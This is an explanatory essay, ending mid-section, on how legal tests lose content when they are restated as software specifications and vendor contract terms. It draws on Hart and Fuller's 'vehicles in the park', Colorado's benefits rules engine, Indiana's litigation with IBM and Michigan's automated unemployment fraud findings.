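# What gets lost when legal standards are rewritten as vendor deliverables

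## Legal tests, contract terms and what can be lost between them

Governments use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes a debt and who has broken a rule. The statutes behind these decisions often require an official to judge, for example, whether a claimant acted with intent, refused to cooperate or needs a treatment. A computer system needs more definite criteria, such as a list of conditions or a score above which it sends a letter, so somebody has to restate the legal test in those terms. When a government buys the system, officials also write the restated test into a contract, and the government pays the supplier for meeting it.

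Specification loss means any part of a legal test that has no counterpart in the specification (the written statement of what a system must do) or in the checks people use to judge the system. It can happen even when a government builds the system itself, because its own programmers also have to write the test down. Contracting may add to the loss, because the supplier's payment depends on the wording of the contract.

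### Open texture

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave the standard example in a lecture at Harvard in 1957. A legal rule forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is much less clear. Hart concluded that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core.

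Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, called this feature of legal language open texture. The words of an open-textured test clearly apply to some cases but leave others to judgement. Hart thought that careful drafting could reduce this uncertainty but never remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully settled what they want. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet is worth the exclusion of cars and buses, but if nobody thought of toy cars, it has not decided whether quiet is worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric one. When a child brings one to the park, an official has to make that choice, and so settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

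A drafter can try to avoid leaving open what counts as a vehicle by picking features of the plain case, such as wheels and a motor, and declaring that anything with those features is a vehicle. Hart objected that this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". He had judges and legislators in mind, but the writer of a software specification does much the same thing.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that Hart had put too much weight on single words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in a park would cover a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount there as a war memorial. He also imagined a statute that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. Police arrest two people under it. One is a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train. The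 other is a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but the statute was aimed at people like the man with the blanket. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications, while Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. Later writers added variations on the park example, including the ambulance, stroller and wheelchair listed in *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999).

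If Hart is right, a programmer automating a rule can encode the core safely and only has to worry about the penumbra. But leaving out the rule's purpose can produce wrong results even in cases that look easy, if Fuller is right. For example, a sleep detector that worked perfectly would report the passenger but not the man with the blanket.

### When rules are cheaper than standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, sets in advance which facts determine the outcome. A standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves people to decide what it requires in each case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually takes more work to create, because lawmakers have to settle its content beforehand, while a standard tends to take more work to use, because people deciding how to act and officials judging what they did have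 to work out the content themselves.

Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on the number of cases. Suppose a rule costs £500,000 to write and £5 to apply, while a standard costs £20,000 to write and £45 to apply. The rule costs £480,000 more at the start but saves £40 a case, so it is cheaper overall after 12,000 cases. In general, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds (R − S) / (s − r), where R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s are the costs of applying them to a single case. A large benefits agency soon handles that many cases, and software brings r closer to zero.

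Besides comparing costs, Kaplow argued that people are more likely to act on a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires. But a rule may cover conduct that it should leave alone, or miss conduct that it should cover. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be long and full of exceptions, so deciding its content in advance does not have to make it crude.

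Legislatures often mix the two forms. In one of Hart's examples, a statute requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leaves an agency to define "fair" by regulation, sometimes only after an inquiry where people can argue either side. In negligence law, courts decide case by case what "reasonable care" requires. Either way, someone with legal authority decides what the test requires, and other people have a chance to argue back. Once a computer system applies the test, many more people take part in deciding what it requires.

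### From statute to service level

Suppose the council that runs Hart's park buys a camera to enforce the ban. The word "vehicle" then passes through six stages.

| Stage | In the invented park | Who decides | What the public can see or contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | "No vehicles in the park" | Elected lawmakers | Anyone can read it; a person facing a fine can dispute its meaning in court |
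| Agency policy | A note exempts ambulances, wheelchairs and toy cars | Officials | Often public; US agencies generally take comments on binding rules but need not do so for interpretive guidance |
| Requirement | "The system shall detect vehicles" | Officials and technical staff | Bidders read the tender documents; park visitors get no hearing |
| Code or label | Annotators mark training images "vehicle" or "not vehicle" | Programmers and annotators, on either side of the contract | Usually hidden |
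| Acceptance criterion | Correct on 98% of 10,000 test images | The supplier proposes, the buyer approves | The two parties can dispute it; outsiders have no role |
| Service level | 98% correct every month, or a lower price | The two parties | The buyer holds the remedy |

A label is a category, such as "fraud", that somebody records for a person or case and that people or systems then treat as a fact. In the park example, "vehicle" becomes a label as soon as an annotator attaches it to an image.

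The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* distinguishes functional requirements, which describe what a product must do ("detect vehicles"), from performance requirements, which describe how well it must do it ("98% correct"). Buyers should normally write requirements in these terms and leave the design to the supplier. For example, a buyer of fire doors asks for doors that resist burning through for 30 minutes and does not specify how to make them.

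Good drafting practice also discourages open texture. A National Academies digest on construction contracts includes a checklist from the Design-Build Institute of America, an industry body. It says drafters should ask whether all readers will interpret each requirement the same way and whether it has an objective, measurable standard. Hart's "vehicle" fails both tests. A conscientious drafter will want to replace it with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the legal concept. One question on the checklist helps preserve the legal standard by asking whether the requirement traces back to something at a higher level. Traceability here means a record that links each rule in a system to the legal provision it carries out. A reader could use that record to notice a provision that has no rule attached.

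The supplier then hands over deliverables, the products, documents or services it owes under the contract. Acceptance criteria are the conditions a delivered system must meet before the buyer has to accept it. Acceptance is a formal act. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Definitions*, which apply to US federal purchases, it is the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of goods for the government or approves services as performance of the contract.

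A British government template sets out in more detail who writes the criteria. The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Terms* (2025) are for contracts that are complex or worth over £20 million. Under *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023), from an earlier version of the template, the supplier drafts the test plans and specifies the test data. The buyer approves the plans but may not unreasonably refuse approval. An annex contains the success criteria for the main milestones, and the parties agree the others. The buyer may send witnesses to the tests, who can log defects and write independent reports. Once the buyer certifies a milestone, the supplier can claim payment for it.

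The schedule defines a defect, or "test issue", as a departure from the requirements in the success criteria, so an error that no criterion covers does not count as one. The severity grades deal mostly with malfunction, and the top grade covers crashes, corrupted databases and lost data. A buyer who wanted to record a wrong legal conclusion as a serious defect would probably have to rely on a broad phrase such as "unexpected functionality".

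A supplier that passes the tests remains responsible for meeting the "Authority Requirements", and the buyer may still reject the work later. But the Cabinet Office's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2025) limits that term to the requirements in certain schedules of the contract, including the service description, the performance levels and the standards. If none of those schedules contains the exemption for wheelchairs, this particular protection does not cover it.

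After delivery, the supplier has to meet service levels, which are measured performance targets, often with a payment due for a miss. The Crown Commercial Service's *Call-Off Schedule 14 (Performance Levels)*, another British template, gives the buyer "service credits" when the supplier misses an indicator. The supplier acknowledges that a credit is a price adjustment and not an estimate of the buyer's loss. The credit also does not include the loss to anyone the system wrongly fined.

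### A camera that passes its test

The council tests its camera on 10,000 images. Of these, 9,900 show ordinary scenes of cars, vans, people on foot and dogs. The other 100 show ambulances on call, wheelchairs and toy cars, all of which the council's policy exempts. The camera gets every ordinary image right but reports all 100 exempt images as forbidden vehicles. It scores 99% and passes, because the acceptance criterion is 98%. It could have misread another 100 ordinary images and still passed.

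A system can fail every hard case and still reach an overall pass mark of T, as long as hard cases make up no more than 1 − T of the test set and it makes no other mistakes. With a pass mark of 98%, it could get 200 hard images wrong in a test set of 10,000. The council could add more hard cases or set a separate pass mark for them. If it required 90% on the 100 hard images alone, this camera would score zero and fail.

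A separate criterion for hard cases still depends on how those cases are labelled. Suppose an annotator who never saw the exemption policy labels the ambulances, wheelchairs and toy cars "vehicle". The same camera with the same outputs now scores 100%, both on the hard cases and overall. The test measures agreement with the annotator, so it no longer checks whether the camera applies the exemption, and nobody checks that anywhere else. The council can also test only the hard cases it has thought of, and Hart argued that lawmakers cannot think of them all.

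The score also does not measure how errors are distributed among visitors. The council's camera scores 99% but misreads the same wheelchair user on every visit. A camera that misread one image in a hundred at random would get the same score, with its errors spread among the visitors.

### Programmers as policymakers

The most influential account of how law is turned into code is *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron. It argues that programmers make policy when they encode law, whether or not they mean to. In a rules-based system, they translate policy into "decision tables", and a "rules engine" then applies the tables to the facts of each case. The translation can change a rule because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, and because programmers seldom know the benefits programme well and may prefer yes-or-no questions to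 weighing several factors. The changed rule then governs every case the system handles. It is in effect a new policy that no authorised official adopted and the public had no chance to comment on. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger later made a related argument about procurement, which they treated as a form of policymaking.

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid (public health cover, mainly for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare payments. From then until April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It turned down pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It also issued food stamps to college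 students who were ineligible because they worked fewer than twenty hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, and caseworkers began entering fictitious data to get round its mistakes. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

The number 900 comes from the state's own notes on its corrections, so it is a count of faulty rules, not of how many people each one hurt. An outside review by the consultancy Deloitte attributed the wrong rules partly to programmers misinterpreting policy, which supports the mechanism that Citron proposed. The case is weaker as evidence about outsourcing, because the errors were in decision tables written by state employees, although a private vendor, EDS, built the rules engine. Open texture also played little part, since whether the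 law sets an asset limit for cancer patients is a question with a definite answer, which the programmers got wrong.

More than a decade later, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributed the erroneous rules in early benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention than to intent. Care and checking can prevent such errors, but they don't show a programmer what the legislature would have wanted for the toy car.

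### Six kinds of loss

The simplest thing to lose is an element of the legal test. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form made applicants choose their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. The form was the only way to apply, so eligibility workers could not correct the omission, and the state agreed to change the form only when it settled a lawsuit. Citron also points to the federal rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, and a programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit.

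A system can also remove the power to treat an unusual case differently. When a provider claimed for twelve services and policy normally allowed ten, some Medicaid payment systems paid for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. The provider could request a human review afterwards, so the power still existed in law, but only those who knew to ask could benefit from it.

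Changes to the burden or standard of proof are harder to spot because they can happen without any change to the wording of the test. The burden determines who has to prove a fact, and the standard determines how convincingly they must prove it. A record-matching system estimates the likelihood that two entries belong to the same person, so whoever picks the cut-off for a match in effect sets a standard of proof. The US Federal Parent Locator Service matched databases to find parents who owed child support, and state agencies then had to move quickly to collect. Wrongly identified parents had to appeal to get the order lifted, and some lost part of their wages before they received any notice.

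The unit of assessment can also be lost. This is the thing the law requires a decision about, such as a person, a fortnight or a single act. The park's ban applies to a person who brings in a vehicle, but the camera is scored per image. Changing the unit can make the same system look very different. Colorado's error rate for food stamp decisions was 7.4%, but when the state auditor sampled food stamp applications, 72% contained at least one error.

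The reasons for a decision can also be lost. An official who refuses an application can normally be asked to explain why. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so people who were refused could not readily tell whether the system had applied a wrong rule or relied on a wrong fact. The remedy depends on which it was, because a wrong rule requires correcting everybody's file rather than just one.

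Finally, a system may lose the ability to follow changes in the law. Courts apply an amended statute from the day it takes effect, but someone has to rewrite the system's code. Under the Cabinet Office's definitions, any reference to a law in the contract includes later amendments, so a requirement that cites a statute changes with it. A requirement that copies the statute's content into a number or a list stays the same until the parties change the contract. The copied version is the one a programmer can use, which is another reason to record its source.

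### The case for rules

Writing law as definite rules has advantages, and Citron grants most of them. Rules let people know in advance where they stand. They require officials to treat like cases alike and make it harder to favour a sympathetic applicant over an awkward one. They also save an agency from thinking through the same question thousands of times. Two officials with the same file may well reach different answers, so human judgement is not a safe baseline. Citron advised automating decisions where consistency matters more than discretion and leaving those that need a standard to people. A statute under which an official "may" do something is a sign that the decision belongs with people.

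Hart, too, accepted that rules work well over wide areas of conduct. Some facts matter so much that little else about a case would change the answer, so a lawmaker knows enough to decide such cases in advance. In other areas, such as which side of the road to drive on, the content of the rule hardly matters as long as everybody can identify it.

Rules in code are also open to inspection, at least in principle. Citron could report 900 incorrect rules in Colorado because programmers had written them in a table and logged each correction. Nobody has a similar list of the ways a thousand caseworkers misread the same regulations, and nobody can correct them all with one edit.

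The benefit depends on someone being able to inspect the rules and someone acting on what they find. A Denver newspaper reported the unlawful treatment of cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. In Texas, the Health and Human Services Commission refused to release the code of its benefits system, and the state's attorney general agreed in 2004 that disclosure would reveal confidential information about clients. Citron answered that the rules contain no client's details. Newer systems may not have a table of rules to release. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one state agency claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

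## Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

State employees wrote the faulty decision tables in Colorado. Indiana handed much more of its welfare system to private companies, including most of the staff, so a contract had to define good work. The state ended that contract after less than three years. It then spent nine years in court with the lead contractor, IBM, first over whether IBM had broken the contract badly enough to justify ending it, and then over what each side owed the other. In a separate case, people refused benefits challenged the reasons the state gave them.

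### From caseworkers to call centres

Governor Mitch Daniels, elected in 2004, called Indiana's arrangements for Medicaid, food stamps and cash welfare "America's worst welfare system", citing high error rates, fraud and poor service. His officials wanted people to apply online or by phone, as in Texas, and a central operation instead of county offices to process the applications. The changes were partly for convenience. Analysts had found that clients were making more than two million unnecessary trips to local offices a year, according to the Indiana Court of Appeals' *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014).

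The agency responsible, the Family and Social Services Administration, began looking for suppliers in October 2005. The other bidders dropped out, leaving only a coalition led by IBM. On 27 December 2006, the state and IBM signed a ten-year agreement worth $1.3 billion. It ran to more than 160 pages, plus 24 schedules and 20 exhibits and appendices. Both sides had experienced lawyers. Everyone knew the project was risky. *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse* (Heinrich and Malatesta, 2022) quotes an agency director as saying, "No one had done this successfully, as far as we know."

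Under the old system, each client had a caseworker who conducted interviews, recorded changes, answered questions and usually had the client's paper file. The Indiana Court of Appeals described the new system in *Perdue v. Murphy* (2010). In March 2007, about 70% of the agency's employees became employees of ACS, IBM's main subcontractor. From October 2007, clients in the first twelve counties dealt with a regional service centre instead of their own caseworker, and staff scanned the documents they sent into an electronic file. By May 2008, the new system covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. The state kept the power to make policy and the final decision on each person's eligibility, but the companies now gathered much of the information behind those decisions.

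### What the contract measured

The agreement began with a list of "Policy Objectives". The first was to provide "efficient, accurate and timely eligibility determinations" for people who qualified for help. Others included expanding access to services, reducing inconvenience and complying with all relevant laws.

Clause 1.4(5) required the parties to read any vague or ambiguous term in line with these objectives. But the objectives could not "change or expand" IBM's obligations unless both sides agreed to a formal change. If applicants found the new system inconvenient, the state could point to the objective of reducing inconvenience, but IBM could reply that it owed only what the other clauses required.

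A separate clause listed eight measures of satisfactory performance. Six were fairly concrete, requiring IBM to follow all the terms of the agreement, keep to the work plans, meet the performance standards in a schedule, get satisfactory audit results, attend meetings and produce accurate reports on time. The last two, which left much more to judgement, were the state's own determination that IBM's work was satisfactory and IBM's "efforts to assist the State in achieving the Policy Objectives".

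The schedule of performance standards tied payments to four types of metrics, which the Indiana Supreme Court listed in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016).

| Class | What it covered | Payment | When it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service levels | Accuracy in processing cases, with stricter error rates than before | Penalties and incentives | Only from "Steady State" |
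| Key performance indicators | Other matters, such as timely processing, document scanning and system availability | About $500 to $5,000 | At first only from Steady State; eleven applied from September 2008 |
| Critical transition milestones | Stages in the move to the new system | $150,000 to $350,000 | During the transition |
| Federal penalties | Penalties that the federal government imposed on the state, for example over food stamp errors | Half of the state's penalty | Only from Steady State, according to IBM |

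The service levels for accuracy were to take effect at Steady State, the stage when the new system would be running in all 92 counties. The state ended the contract before then, so the payments for inaccurate processing never came into force, although those for late processing did. The first Policy Objective had included both "accurate" and "timely."

There was a case for waiting to measure accuracy, because error rates during a changeover depend partly on old files and newly trained staff, and a supplier would probably charge more to accept that risk. But applicants in the first twelve counties had to use the new system from October 2007, whatever stage the contract had reached.

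The payments also put far more weight on introducing the system than on how well it ran. IBM owed at least thirty times as much for missing a transition milestone as for missing an indicator. Indiana paid IBM about $437 million over 36 months, an average of roughly $12 million a month. A $5,000 payment was about 0.04% of that monthly average.

### IBM's reply to 36 complaints

Calls went unanswered and decisions came late as soon as the first counties switched over. IBM did not cause all of these problems. A recession more than doubled unemployment in Indiana, and after floods in 2008 the state moved about a third of the workforce to emergency applications. The state also gave IBM extra work, including a new health insurance plan that attracted more applicants than officials had predicted. In October 2008, the director of the division in charge still gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of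 ten in a satisfaction survey.

In March 2009, the agency's new head, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems. They included long waits at local offices, wrongly categorised documents, high staff turnover, letters that never reached clients and late decisions on food stamps and Medicaid. IBM replied that 21 of the 36 did not relate to any measure or performance standard in the contract, and that another six related to standards not yet in force.

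By IBM's count, that left nine of the state's 36 complaints. Neither appeal court went through the list item by item. If IBM was right, three-quarters of the complaints did not correspond to any metric then in force. The state could point to the seventh measure, its own satisfaction, which was broad enough to cover all 36. Whether the other 27 fell outside the contract therefore depended on how much legal weight its vaguer terms carried.

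IBM agreed to a plan of corrections in July 2009 anyway. Later that month, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid found that Indiana was "consistently not meeting Federal eligibility processing requirements". The agency had received reports of people wrongly losing coverage and of refusals without proper notice of the right to appeal. Murphy reported in September that IBM had added staff and improved the technology, but that applications were taking as long as before.

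The state then chose a "hybrid" system that brought back local offices and face-to-face contact. It asked IBM to implement it, but the two sides could not agree on a price. In October the state announced it was ending the contract. Daniels said that IBM had tried hard and that the trouble was "a flawed concept".

### When is a breach serious enough?

The state could end the contract at any time, but ending it because of IBM's failures affected what each side owed. To end it on those grounds, the state had to prove a breach that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". This contractual test requires judgment and has no numerical threshold, and three courts applied it in three different ways.

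Judge David Dreyer of the Marion Superior Court ruled for IBM in July 2012 after a six-week trial, but wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract*. The state had estimated that IBM's operation processed at least 80,000 of about a million applications late over twelve months. Dreyer weighed these delays against the state's gains, including less fraud, lower costs and more welfare recipients in work. He concluded that the heart of the contract "remained intact, although sometimes beating irregularly".

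Dreyer also relied heavily on the metrics. IBM consistently met 19 of 24 key performance indicators, including those for scanning documents and keeping the system available. Under the contract, IBM owed the same payment for missing a deadline as for missing any of these, so he treated timeliness as no more important than the rest. He decided that IBM could perform the contract either by meeting an indicator or by paying for missing it. First Data, which monitored the contract for the state, had taken much the same view. Its witness testified that a late month for which IBM had paid was "technically not a contractual breach".

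A supplier can meet 19 of 24 indicators, including those for quick and reliable scanning, and still miss the one that matters most to applicants, which is how long they wait for food stamps.

In February 2014, the Indiana Court of Appeals reversed Dreyer's decision by two votes to one. Based on the Policy Objectives, the majority described the heart of the contract as providing services to the poor in compliance with federal law. It concluded that IBM had failed to do this, regardless of how well it scanned documents. The majority also rejected the idea that IBM could pay instead of performing, because such payments did not limit the state's right under the agreement to end the contract.

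Judge Friedlander, dissenting, thought that "as a whole" called for the kind of balancing Dreyer had done, especially in a contract with some goals that nobody could measure in numbers. He argued that under the majority's approach, even a single problem with one person's access to benefits might count as a material breach. IBM also objected that the majority had never dealt with the part of clause 1.4(5) that stopped the Policy Objectives from expanding IBM's duties.

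In March 2016, the Indiana Supreme Court accepted IBM's point about the clause but still ruled against the company. It held that when a contract sets its own standard for a material breach, that standard replaces the general test courts otherwise use. The Policy Objectives therefore could not create duties on their own. They still counted where another term referred to them, as the eighth measure did by requiring IBM to help the state achieve them. The interpretation clause also gave them some weight.

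The court also considered the seventh measure, the state's satisfaction. It asked whether a reasonable person in the state's position would have been dissatisfied, rather than taking the state's word for it. That test was easily met, because one of IBM's own executives had testified that the state had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009. The court added the repeated failures on timeliness, which IBM's payments did not excuse. Together the failures amounted to a material breach, although none was serious enough alone. The recession and the floods gave IBM no defense, because it had never used the contract's procedures for claiming relief.

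### Metrics or purposes

Dreyer used the price list to decide what mattered, while the Court of Appeals looked to the contract's public purposes. The Supreme Court held that purposes count to the extent that the contract makes them part of how it measures performance, so the outcome depends on drafting. Without the seventh and eighth measures, the state would have had to rely mostly on late applications, for which IBM had already made the agreed payments, and on the general duty to follow the contract's other terms. It might still have won, but with far fewer failures to add together.

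A supplier can fairly object to a court later judging its work by broad purposes, because it sets its price by the duties in the contract and could not easily price that risk. Indiana had also agreed to very small payments for most failures. But clients had no part in negotiating the indicators, and the state still owed them all its duties under federal law, including those the contract did not measure.

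Heinrich and Malatesta explain why better drafting might not have solved the problem. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not say what should happen in every possible situation. Welfare contracts are especially likely to be incomplete, because demand changes with the economy and outsiders can't easily judge the quality of a service. Indiana handled more than a million applications a year, many of which depended on individual circumstances. Adding fixed terms also makes a contract harder to adjust. They argue that governments should rely more on trust and shared expectations alongside the formal terms.

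Their evidence comes from one failed contract, so it cannot show that a looser one would have succeeded. They also accept that courts find it hard to enforce agreements based on trust. But the litigation suggests that courts can enforce vague terms that are written down, since the Supreme Court enforced several, including the state's reasonable dissatisfaction and IBM's efforts to help. Enforcement took almost six years from the first lawsuit, too late to help applicants who needed food in 2008.

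### Who paid for the missing caseworkers

After the 2016 ruling, the state still owed IBM $49.5 million for subcontracts and equipment it had taken over. In August 2017, the trial court found that IBM owed the state $128 million in damages. It subtracted what the state owed IBM, including a small amount for extra work, and ordered the company to pay the remaining $78.2 million.

The Indiana Supreme Court upheld this award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). Its main opinion dealt only with when interest on IBM's $49.5 million should start. In a later version from October 2019, the court set the date at 14 March 2018, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019).

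Justice Slaughter dissented in part over $125 million of the $128 million, which covered the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system, with its additional staff and offices. He agreed that IBM had broken the contract, but pointed out that the contract had required only the original call-centre system. When the state wanted the hybrid, it had asked IBM for a price, which suggests that both sides saw it as extra work. Slaughter would have treated the added costs as a more remote kind of loss, which the contract capped at $3 million. The courts had accepted that the two systems were "essentially the same".

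Indiana left face-to-face help out of its specification because the state had deliberately designed the system to need less such help. If Slaughter was right, the state should bear the cost of restoring it, but under the majority's ruling IBM paid much of that cost. Slaughter warned that such rulings would lead suppliers to avoid working for the state or charge more to cover duties they had never agreed to.

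### "Failure" and "refusal" to cooperate

While the state and IBM argued about the contract, applicants challenged the decisions they had received. The American Civil Liberties Union of Indiana filed a class action for them in March 2008.

An applicant first had an interview and then received Form 2032, a checklist with boxes showing which kinds of proof the agency wanted. According to the Indiana Supreme Court in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the agency denied an application, or stopped a current recipient's benefits, if any necessary document was missing at the deadline. It then sent a notice with a standard coded reason, such as code 315, "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The notice did not identify the missing document.

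A document could count as missing even if the applicant had done nothing wrong. The applicants' lawyers said the agency might lose a document it had received, ask for one it had no right to request, reject one that contained the necessary information, or forget to ask for one properly. According to the Indiana Court of Appeals, an estimated 1.2% of the documents that arrived remained "un-indexed", meaning staff had not matched them to a case. If an applicant sends five documents and each has a 1.2% chance of remaining un-indexed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.988⁵, or about 6%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and it does not estimate how many people lost benefits as a result.

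The applicants also argued that the agency was using the wrong legal test for food stamps. The federal statute makes a household ineligible if it "refuses to cooperate" in providing necessary information. Under the regulations, a household refuses only if it is able to cooperate and clearly shows that it will not. A household that misses an interview has failed to cooperate, but it has not refused unless it declines to be interviewed. If there is any question about which happened, the household "shall not be denied" under the regulations, and the agency must help it.

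On this reading, Indiana had dropped the applicant's state of mind from the test, even though a person whose payslip disappeared in a scanning centre has not refused anything. The trial court and the Court of Appeals agreed with the applicants.

In 2012, the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously reversed on this point. It noted that the statute makes people who refuse ineligible but does not limit ineligibility to them. Congress could have written that the state may deny benefits "only if" a household refuses, but it had not. The court also relied on a regulation about delays, which allows the agency to deny an application that cannot go forward by the thirtieth day if the household is at fault. The household is at fault if it has failed to complete the process even though the agency has taken every step required to help. Under the applicants' reading, this regulation would have had no effect.

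Under federal law, the agency must deny an application immediately if the household refuses to cooperate. If the household merely fails to cooperate, the agency can wait or deny the application on the thirtieth day, but only after doing what the law requires of it.

Failure is a lawful ground, so a code of "failure" does not misstate the law. A narrower loss is still possible. Failure is a ground only if the agency has given the required help, and the wording of the codes does not mention this condition. Caseworkers may have checked it without recording it. The applicants had not argued that Indiana ignored the condition, so the court did not decide whether Indiana had done so.

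### Reasons reduced to a code

The applicants won their challenge to the notices. The US Supreme Court had held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people facing the loss of welfare benefits must receive notice "detailing the reasons". The Indiana Supreme Court decided that Indiana's codes gave the agency's conclusion but not the facts behind it. The notices for Medicaid, food stamps and cash welfare therefore violated the constitutional right to due process.

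The state argued that applicants could compare the notice with their earlier checklist or call a free phone number. The court rejected both suggestions. The checklist came before the decision, so it could not explain the refusal, and the state could not make people phone for information it already had a duty to give them. A better notice would also take little extra work, because an agency that has refused an application must already know why. Earlier, in the Indiana Court of Appeals, the agency's lawyer had been unable to say why a caseworker could not name the missing document.

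Of the six kinds of loss, this is the loss of reasons. Someone who knows that the agency is missing a bank statement can send another copy or show that it arrived, but someone accused only of failing to cooperate has to prove that every document arrived on time. The Court of Appeals pointed out that the new system spared the agency from keeping paper files and in effect made applicants keep complete records of their own.

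Sheila Perdue, whose name the case carries, had severe hearing loss and had received food stamps and Medicaid for several years. In late 2007, she had to renew them through a telephone interview. She could not hear the interviewer properly and asked to meet in person, but learned that she could not. She then went to a help centre. Staff there did not help her with the forms, so she filled them in as well as she could. The agency ended her benefits, in part for "failure to cooperate". Indiana's Supreme Court held that the agency had violated disability law by not making reasonable adjustments for her, but did not require the state to give her a caseworker.

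IBM's part in these refusals is less certain. Neither court found that IBM or its subcontractors had written the codes, and the class included applicants throughout Indiana, including those in counties that never switched to the new system. But the contract did affect the chance of anyone noticing a wrong refusal. If the timeliness indicator counted every decision as a processed application, a quick refusal over a lost payslip would have met it. The service levels for accuracy might have exposed the mistake, but they did not apply until Steady State.

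## Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud

Michigan law required intent for a finding of unemployment fraud, whereas Indiana could lawfully refuse applicants even if their failure to cooperate was unintentional. Yet from October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to issue tens of thousands of fraud findings. Private suppliers had helped design and build the system, which had no way to determine people's intent.

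### What counted as fraud

The statute, in the Michigan Legislature's *2010 Michigan Compiled Laws*, covered people who tried to obtain or increase a benefit by making a false statement "knowing it to be false" or by failing to disclose a material fact "knowingly and willfully with intent to defraud". Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised the test in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The agency had to determine that it had overpaid the claimant and that an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission had caused the overpayment.

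A claimant who reports take-home pay instead of gross pay may therefore owe money without having committed fraud. In Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the law professor Michele Gilman says that most overpayments happen because a worker or employer makes a mistake on a form.

Claimants had to repay the benefits whether or not the overpayment involved fraud, but fraud added a penalty. The penalty was twice the overpayment for a first offence involving less than $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. Interest ran at 1% a month. Under the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *General Penalty Provisions Including for Intentional Misrepresentation* (2012), the agency could also refer cases above $3,500 for prosecution as felonies.

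Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal lawsuit is named, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The penalty, which rested on a finding of intent, made up four-fifths of her bill before interest. The agency later overturned that finding.

### From a mismatch to a debt

A case could start when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by reporting that the worker had quit, or when MiDAS found a conflict between benefit payments and the wages employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency needed to know what a claimant had earned in each week of benefits, so it asked employers for weekly figures. If an employer did not supply them, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among the 13 weeks, a method known as income spreading.

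Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in her dissent from a 2023 appeal decision (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*). Mary Doe is out of work in January and receives benefits, then earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS divides the $1,300 by the 13 weeks in the quarter, counts her as having earned $100 in each week, and flags her January benefits as improper.

The same thing would happen to anyone who honestly claimed benefits in one part of a quarter and worked in another, unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Unemployment insurance exists for people who move in and out of work, so such cases are ordinary. One claimant's notice listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. Australia's Robodebt scheme later relied on similar averaging.

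MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account. Because MiDAS searched six years of records, many recipients had stopped claiming benefits long before, and the agency did not check whether their addresses were still valid. The form referred vaguely to "a question of eligibility and/or qualification". It did not explain what the agency suspected or warn that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud.

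The first question on the form was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The second was why the claimant had felt entitled to them, with eight possible answers that determined the outcome.

| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for the claimant; someone else filed the claim | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid when reporting; reported net pay; did not understand how to report; thought the employer had reported | Repayment, but no fraud |
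| "Other" | The case left the automated process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

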